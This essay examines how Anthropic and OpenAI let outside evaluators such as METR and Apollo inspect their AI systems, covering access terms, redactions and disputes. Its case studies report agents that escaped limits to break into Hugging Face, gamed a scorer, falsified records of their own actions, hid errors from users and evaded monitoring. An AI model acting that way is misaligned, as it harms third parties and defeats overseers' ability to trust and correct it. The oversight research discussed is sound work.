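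The original claim rests on two anonymous sources and one existing contract, seen by Reuters, that requires an evaluator to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information. That clause is common in business and doesn't prove that anyone wanted to suppress bad news. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of the claim, since a right to approve a report is editorial control in the ordinary sense. The situation was also changing quickly. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

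OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms of that summer's monitoring test, which barred METR and Redwood Research from disclosing redactions. OpenAI may have changed its practice by October, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. According to The Straits Times, each group sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers worked on company devices that "never left the premises", so at least one of the measures Reuters heard about was already in use.

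The ban on working at two developers could have caused more trouble than the chaperones, because there are so few skilled evaluators. If it covered whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-November METR had agreements with both, so any surviving ban presumably covers only individuals. That would stop an evaluator from taking one developer's recent secrets to the other, but it would also stop her from seeing first-hand that both had made the same mistake.

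The same fact can also be both a trade secret and a warning. Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train its model, and an evaluator finds that the method trains the model to hide its mistakes. To write a useful report, the evaluator would have to disclose something about the method, and the company could sincerely object. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

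Evaluators may also soften a report when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They later said that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment in drafting and redacting. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Still, Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, seems right that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

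### The six arrangements compared

In all six cases the developer chose the evaluator. The table gives the other terms that the companies, the evaluators and the press have reported. Its sources for METR's work at Anthropic are CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Its main source for OpenAI is thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length.

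| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Systems and staff | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not reported | No prior approval; Anthropic can redact within set categories |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Not reported | Under discussion in October | Not reported | Under discussion in October |
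| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI approves | Four months | Two public reports, with redactions and limits on using staff statements |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Findings public after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
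| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents; researchers who can give context | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

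Anthropic's agreement with METR, which it announced on 15 October, comes closest to the September promises. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices without its approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, but METR can say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

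Anthropic compared METR's presence to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison helps describe the daily work, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or dismiss them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic wants it to be.

METR is also the only evaluator on the top level of a three-level system. Evaluators on the bottom level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic has good reason to be cautious at first with evaluators it doesn't know, but an evaluator on the bottom level who hopes to move up may try to please the company. Anthropic could reduce that risk by basing promotion on competence and on whether the evaluator protects confidential information, and by publishing its promotion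 decisions.

Faculty, a London firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. Accenture is a poor fit for these criteria. According to Constantin, Anthropic is paying it at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The money may cover much more than evaluation. Anthropic has acknowledged that payment for evaluators should come from pooled or government funds, and wrote that it was paying only because neither exists yet. Still, Faculty's parent company has a lot to lose if Anthropic takes offence.

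In its announcement of 16 November, OpenAI described the access more modestly than Altman had, saying that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's. WXPR reported that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied to critics on social media that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. She may well be right, since a company can give evaluators deep access to some tools and models and no access to others.

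The gap matters most for questions about the company's own conduct. thezvi, who welcomed the programme and thought all four partners credible, pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can examine such practices at Anthropic. Transluce may be able to do so partly at OpenAI during its planned second visit, when it would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

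Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems in training runs, and those staff are the main audience for their work. This could make models safer, but it looks more like consulting than auditing, as thezvi also remarks. Mother Jones objects more generally that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is reasonable because the four have different jobs, but it also makes it harder for an evaluator to object that the others got better terms.

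### Set claims and free priorities

Apollo will assess whether models engage in subversion, meaning they try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI already found that the model had begun leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

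Apollo's assignment consists of four claims that it will try to confirm or refute:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This is claim testing, but Apollo had a large part in setting the claims. Apollo had proposed almost the same four on 1 October, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), as things any developer must be able to say with confidence to keep building advanced AI safely.

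The wording changed in two places. In October, Apollo wanted evidence that a model "does not have a propensity for subversion", while the pilot's second claim is only that tests do not elicit it. A model that recognises a test could meet the pilot's claim without meeting the original one. Apollo's October list also said that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas the pilot claims only that it would be detectable, which could be true even if nobody looked for it. These may just be differences of phrasing, but if Apollo applies the pilot's claims literally, OpenAI will find them easier to meet.

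The claims also depend on one another, since a clean result on the third is weak evidence without a good result on the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI's agents complete a million tasks inside the company and attempt subversion in five of them. If Apollo reads 10,000 records at random, it has only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five (1 − 0.99⁵). If a monitor flags each attempt with a probability of 80% and Apollo reads everything it flags, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if the monitor's mistakes are independent. But if the model reasons in a way that the monitor never flags, Apollo will probably find nothing by either method.

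METR has no such list and sets its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. It is looking for misaligned behaviour of any kind, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can revise its searches and experiments as it learns. If METR finds that the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it can drop its other plans and pursue that. But it would presumably need to negotiate for an earlier model's records if it suspected that model had learned to do the same.

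METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. In October it said that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. They intend it to be broader than the summer exercise but have not yet agreed on its scope.

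In principle, Apollo can study a single question across training, testing and internal use, while METR can study many questions about one stage of training. Together they could cover a good deal, but neither is free to pursue a problem beyond those limits. In November 2025 OpenAI described its independent lab work as "open-ended testing" in which outside teams apply their own methods. Evaluators have since gained much more access to the company, and Apollo has accepted a more specific assignment.

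### Redaction, attestation and stating limits

Apollo has published the terms that govern its reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That information can include the evidence behind a conclusion, so a reader might learn that Apollo thinks training rewarded subversion but not see the examples that persuaded it. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

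The rule against suppressing unfavourable findings is valuable, but hard to enforce when a finding is also confidential. OpenAI would naturally cite confidentiality, perhaps sincerely. Much then depends on how specific the categories of confidential information are. Anthropic's list for METR is fairly short, and an outsider can roughly imagine what "customer data" covers. But OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "intellectual property", which could include nearly anything about how a company trains its models.

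Redaction can remove important evidence from a report even when the evaluator reaches its own conclusions. Anthropic invited METR to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an arrangement that predates the embedded evaluations and is separate from them. METR published its report on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the key findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, responded, "We redacted a lot," in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

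His argument is serious, because METR was worried about that kind of acceleration. McCandlish also said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, and METR's public warning was unflattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. So the redactions didn't silence METR, but readers have to take more of the report on trust. It is unclear whether the categories in the October agreement would have allowed the same redactions. An explanation of why research is speeding up isn't customer data, though parts of it might count as details of architecture.

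Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, in which the company vouches for the information. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training, Apollo could look for logs that show the gap. Without access to them, it could ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

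Such a rule makes sense because engineers misremember things, and a casual remark over lunch shouldn't appear in a public report as an established fact. A company may also not want one employee's guess to count as its official position, particularly when it could end up in court. But journalists and accident investigators handle the same problem by looking for a second witness, without asking the organisation under investigation to confirm what the first one said. It isn't clear that two engineers independently telling Apollo about the monitor would be enough to establish the finding.

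The right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to attest to embarrassing facts, because a refusal is also embarrassing. That reason is weaker if readers can't tell what OpenAI refused to confirm. For example, a report that "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring" might refer to two weeks without any monitoring or to a disagreement about a date.

Apollo calls its right to describe such conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. Each of its two reports will list questions that Apollo could not assess. This keeps readers from making the common mistake of taking "the evaluators found no subversion" to mean that there was none, when the evaluators had no way to look for it. The right also lets Apollo complain publicly during the work, as it soon did.

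Transluce has accepted a stricter limit on publication. It will examine some unreleased models but can't publish results about internal-only ones. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this. But the Hugging Face incident began during internal use, so the public will have to rely on the other evaluators for information about the models that worry people most.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

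In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained publicly that OpenAI understood the whole assignment to be "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). TechCrunch reported the dispute on 4 December.

OpenAI's Mark Chen accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Roon, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the "part" in question was the complete training run of a frontier model he called GPT-Next, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

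These accounts are mostly compatible. Chen confirmed that he meant OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to that point, measured by computing power, so he could fairly call it a great deal of material. Meinke could also fairly call it one part of one model's training, because reinforcement learning is only one phase. Roon's description is harder to reconcile with Meinke's unless Roon meant the complete reinforcement learning run and not the earlier phases. The main disagreement is over whether Apollo will get only this run or will get more later.

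OpenAI's November announcement partly supports each side. It divides Apollo's work into two stages, and Apollo plans a first report on training incentives and a second on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Starting with a training run would fit that plan. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, and to evaluation results as well as training data, which is more than a single run of one model would provide.

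If the run turned out to be the full scope, it would match the four claims poorly. Apollo could learn a lot from it about whether training incentivised subversion in that model. It could also test the model's checkpoints and examine its reasoning for signs that a monitor might catch. But training records don't show what happened when OpenAI's staff used models, which is the subject of the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

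In a memo, the safety research group Nightingale similarly argued that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient for what Apollo is supposed to verify. Its researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Nightingale isn't a party to the agreement and may not know everything Apollo can see. Apollo's terms do at least allow it to publish such a result and explain why.

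Apollo seems to have the same run as METR, since OpenAI describes both in the same terms. Two groups with different methods will probably learn more about that run than either would alone. But a second look at this run is unlikely to reveal problems in OpenAI's other models or in other phases of training.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who is right. The complaint would be strong if OpenAI had refused a request from Apollo for records of internal use, but if Apollo hadn't yet asked for them, Chen's invitation to request more access would be a reasonable answer. Confidentiality may prevent Apollo from describing its requests in detail, but Apollo could perhaps say how many it had made and how many OpenAI had granted.

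Chen's complaint about timing also deserves some sympathy, because negotiations are difficult when one side conducts them in public. But Apollo has little other leverage. It can't compel OpenAI to hand over anything, and the pilot will be over by the time Apollo's final report appears. As of 5 December the talks were continuing and nobody had given a date for that report.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. When it signed, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. An evaluator can reasonably accept a weak agreement in the hope of a better one later, but meanwhile the developer can tell the public that independent experts are working inside the company.

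### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some of the people who know most about OpenAI's dealings with evaluators no longer work there. Between Altman's promise in September and the November announcement, the company dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to thezvi, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the break-in.

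The ostensible reason for firing them, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately in some form during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi takes no position on whether this justified the firing.

The three researchers have since criticised the embedded programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and they think its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The researchers have reason to think badly of a company that had just fired them, but OpenAI's published terms do offer less than an employee's access.

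Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that they worked on safety, or that they had dealt with outside evaluators. An outsider can't check what information they shared, whether they had good reason to believe they were allowed to share it, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach in another department the same way. The evaluators may know what they received, but probably not what OpenAI's internal rules permitted. The public evidence fits both the explanation that OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule and the explanation that it punished people for being too helpful to investigators.

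Both explanations could make the remaining staff more careful, as thezvi also points out. An engineer who doesn't know what her former colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything that might be a violation. Apollo's terms might make talking to its evaluators seem riskier still. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names, and the evaluators must keep a record of formal conversations. If someone who isn't on the list approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as WXPR reported. So if an engineer who isn't on the list wanted to report that her manager had ignored a warning, Apollo would have to tell the company before she could give details.

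OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. A company needs some control over such conversations, or anyone who leaked a trade secret to an evaluator could call it a safety concern. But attestation has the same drawback as the list. To publish the engineer's statement without other proof, Apollo would have to take it to her employer, who might easily guess that it came from her.

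If few employees approach Apollo during its four months, they may have nothing worrying to report, or they may be afraid to speak. Apollo won't easily be able to tell which. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish them for it, would protect honest employees and make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken the rule. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks. Its staff may not fully trust this until one of them tells METR something embarrassing and keeps her job.

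## What outsiders found after developers had looked

If a developer's own examination made outside work redundant, outsiders who later studied the same matter would learn little that the company didn't already know. Few published cases can test this, because a test requires accounts of the same systems or events from both the developer and outsiders. In the two best cases, both from 2026, METR tested how Anthropic monitors its AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

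### Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic had studied its own monitoring before METR tested it. In February it issued a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work, and the report described many of the systems that monitor its agents. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of that report. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems themselves, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of its kind. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered his questions.

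Rein found several weaknesses that METR (2026) describes as novel, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. Rein suspected that the monitoring system still had at least 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents could find or exploit. His examination was useful even though Anthropic's staff had built the system and written about its risks.

Although the monitor was not hard to get past, METR says that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report. Rein thought the monitoring would miss many individual attacks by a badly misaligned model but would very likely catch at least some within days or weeks.

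The conclusion held partly because the models were bad at planning attacks. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked them to identify which were which. The best model got 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher got about 90% on 12 of the same questions. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the models not knowing how it worked. A later model that was better at planning, or that had been trained on the relevant code, might change this assessment considerably.

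Outsiders still can't tell how serious each weakness was. Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff saw a redacted version. METR published a short notice in March and more detailed findings in May. Rein tested only some of the systems, and he noted that Anthropic was already working on security improvements that would make one of his scenarios unlikely. Anthropic's staff had therefore anticipated at least part of what he found.

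### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI looked into its agents' behaviour several times before the attack on Hugging Face, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was meant only to supply them with software. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with internet access that the agents were not supposed to have.

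On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and saw that the agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the server failed under the load, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents started a new message board the next day.

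Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. On 7 July, four days before the attack began, the company could truthfully have told a critic that it had already investigated its agents' misuse of the server.

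Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI, was the first outsider to find the attack. It announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after another internal alert. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. OpenAI's own monitoring eventually helped, but establishing what had happened required records from both companies.

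### Why the outside investigation took six days

OpenAI had been investigating for nine days when three outsiders arrived on the evening of 29 July: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how their understanding changed over three visits.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for more and received about 200 others, plus the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how much was missing.

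On the second visit they estimated how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. They searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found it for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent whose transcript they had.

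They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have lacked one of its most worrying findings.

OpenAI deserves some credit, since it didn't have to invite the investigators back and its staff collected the larger set during a busy time. But the investigators had proposed something similar on 3 August, and OpenAI had chosen to continue with the set they already had because gathering the rest would take substantially longer. The missing transcripts came to light because outsiders checked whether the sample was complete.

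### The two reports compared

OpenAI and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, published their reports on the same day. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The table shows the main differences between them.

| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July, including the company's response | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
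| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer |
| Falsified records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified entries, all apparently small trials |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during training and sometimes earned rewards | Outside the agreed scope |
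| OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes | Described at length | Outside the agreed scope |

The disagreement over motive matters because it affects what a developer should fix. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a second check on how they had obtained the answer, and they spent most of their effort trying to get past it. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive. OpenAI had never switched on the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

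However, the two explanations overlap. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI also mentions attempts to trick the scorer, but doesn't give them as the reason for the attack.

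The two reports are harder to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI may mean that agents never managed to change a log after the event, and the investigators didn't find a case of that either. But they found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, which they thought were the kind of record a grader would use. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't address the difference in their own.

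Wijk and colleagues also describe, but don't reproduce, the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which Forlini noticed were missing from OpenAI's report. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. This makes it difficult to blame the attack on vague instructions. The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

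OpenAI could explain things that the outsiders had agreed not to study. For example, its staff reviewed old training runs and found that an agent that couldn't complete a task with the tools provided had taken control of its computer to finish the job, and had earned a reward for it. OpenAI also disclosed that agents running a different unreleased model broke into its cloud systems on 19 July. No outsider forced OpenAI to publish these unflattering findings.

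OpenAI also claims that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. It calls some of the experiments behind this claim preliminary. The investigators couldn't check the claim because safeguards were outside their scope.

The comparison probably understates what the outsiders contributed. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outsiders' assessment would inform its own report, and it received their drafts from 1 August. Nobody outside the company can tell which of its conclusions it would have reached without their work.

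### Limits of the outside investigation

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing explanations in the most direct way, by repeating the task with one thing changed. For instance, if the agents had stopped attacking when they had only solvable tasks, that would have been good evidence that impossible tasks caused the attack. Instead, the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote.

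Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages about them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

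GPT-5.6 Sol was also the other model involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. Its summaries tended to favour the agents it was reading about. In one case it summarised a plainly malicious and dishonest act without making clear that it was either. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but couldn't rule them out. Investigators would normally avoid relying on a participant to summarise the evidence, but no human team could have read everything in the time available. OpenAI reviewed millions of its own training and test runs, so it presumably depended on AI for much of the reading too.

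OpenAI supplied the evidence and the tools for analysing it, including about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR took no payment. OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report contained more than 100, so readers have much less evidence for checking the conclusions.

Some of these weaknesses would apply to any investigation of an incident this large. They are reasons to treat the counts as estimates and to be cautious about motives. They affect the main findings less, because the investigators read many of the messages themselves and could see that agents had coordinated the attack.

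### A study of four developers

METR had also tried to assess several companies together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questionnaires about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. The Hugging Face attack differed because OpenAI had started those agents itself, but METR had publicly warned about unauthorised behaviour by internal agents several weeks earlier.

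The developers already knew most of the facts about their own systems, so METR mainly added an independent judgment and a view across all four companies. No developer could easily have produced that wider view, since competitors don't show one another their unreleased models. But the public lost much of the benefit because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. Readers can learn that monitoring had gaps, for example, but not which company had the largest ones.

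In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may be true, but METR relied heavily on the companies' own descriptions of their safeguards. Rein had tested Anthropic's monitoring and found flaws that a questionnaire would not have revealed, because Anthropic didn't know about them. METR describes no similar test at the other three companies.

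### When insiders were ahead and outsiders were wrong

Developers sometimes find a problem first and disclose it. OpenAI's staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, three weeks before the outside report. OpenAI itself also discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had been leaving instructions for later models to hide errors. In both cases, the company had training records that nobody else could have searched.

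Insiders can also correct outsiders. The investigators could trace only three of their 15 messages to an author, but OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Until their third visit, the investigators also mistook part of an agent's name for a project phase. These errors were small, and better access corrected them.

Researchers with only ordinary access made a more prominent mistake. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made its model worse.

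Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test was weak evidence about its mathematical ability. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions, a smaller drop than in the original test.

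Developers fear false alarms like this one, and a conversation with OpenAI's engineers might have prevented it. But other outsiders found the mistake within days, because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the model's answers. An equally bad test inside a company might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

Outside evaluators probably make more mistakes than published reports suggest, because they can fix errors before publication when a developer comments on a draft. Wijk and colleagues made corrections after OpenAI's feedback, but readers don't know how many of these fixed a real error.

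### Whether internal findings reach the public

Even a thorough internal examination can't replace outside research for the public if the company doesn't publish the results. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a partial example. METR reviewed the section on whether AI might automate AI research and noted that it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey on how Anthropic's staff use its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Anthropic summarised the results, but the public couldn't examine the evidence behind its conclusion or METR's opinion of it.

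The best-known dispute over a developer's own research took place at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with Google colleagues and University of Washington linguists, including Emily Bender, on the dangers of large language models. It discussed the models' energy use, the biases in their training data and the risk that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

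Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when the rules required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that authors often gave short notice and that reviewers normally checked for confidential information, not gaps in the literature. Thousands of Google employees and outside supporters signed a letter of protest.

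The paper came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and became one of the most cited works on the subject. Google could tell its own staff to take their names off the paper, but Bender didn't need the company's permission to publish. If all the authors had worked for Google, it might have kept the paper out of print. Because the paper is public, readers can judge whether Dean's criticism was fair and whether it justified withdrawing the paper.

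The reports about OpenAI's economic research are harder to judge. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that the company had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harms of AI, such as lost jobs. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate.

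Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid difficult subjects, but that it was also responsible for building solutions because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economists did rigorous work on how people use AI, including where it might cause disruption. OpenAI had also published a widely read paper in 2023 on which jobs language models might affect.

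Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its own money, but a company that publishes a finding only when it can offer a solution will hold back the problems it doesn't know how to solve. No specific suppressed study has become public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld sound research, rejected weak research or stopped doing the work. The former employee who spoke to Transformer, also anonymously, described something similar.

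### Why these cases don't give a rate

These cases can't show how often developers miss serious problems. A real figure would show how much outside work is worth, but the 20% miss rate in the example of the two tests was hypothetical.

The developers chose when to let outsiders in. An Anthropic employee initiated Rein's exercise, and a company that volunteers for such a test may be more careful than most, which would make insiders look better than they usually are. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood after a public disaster had already shown that the company missed something. That timing has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how the two biases compare in size, so they may not cancel out.

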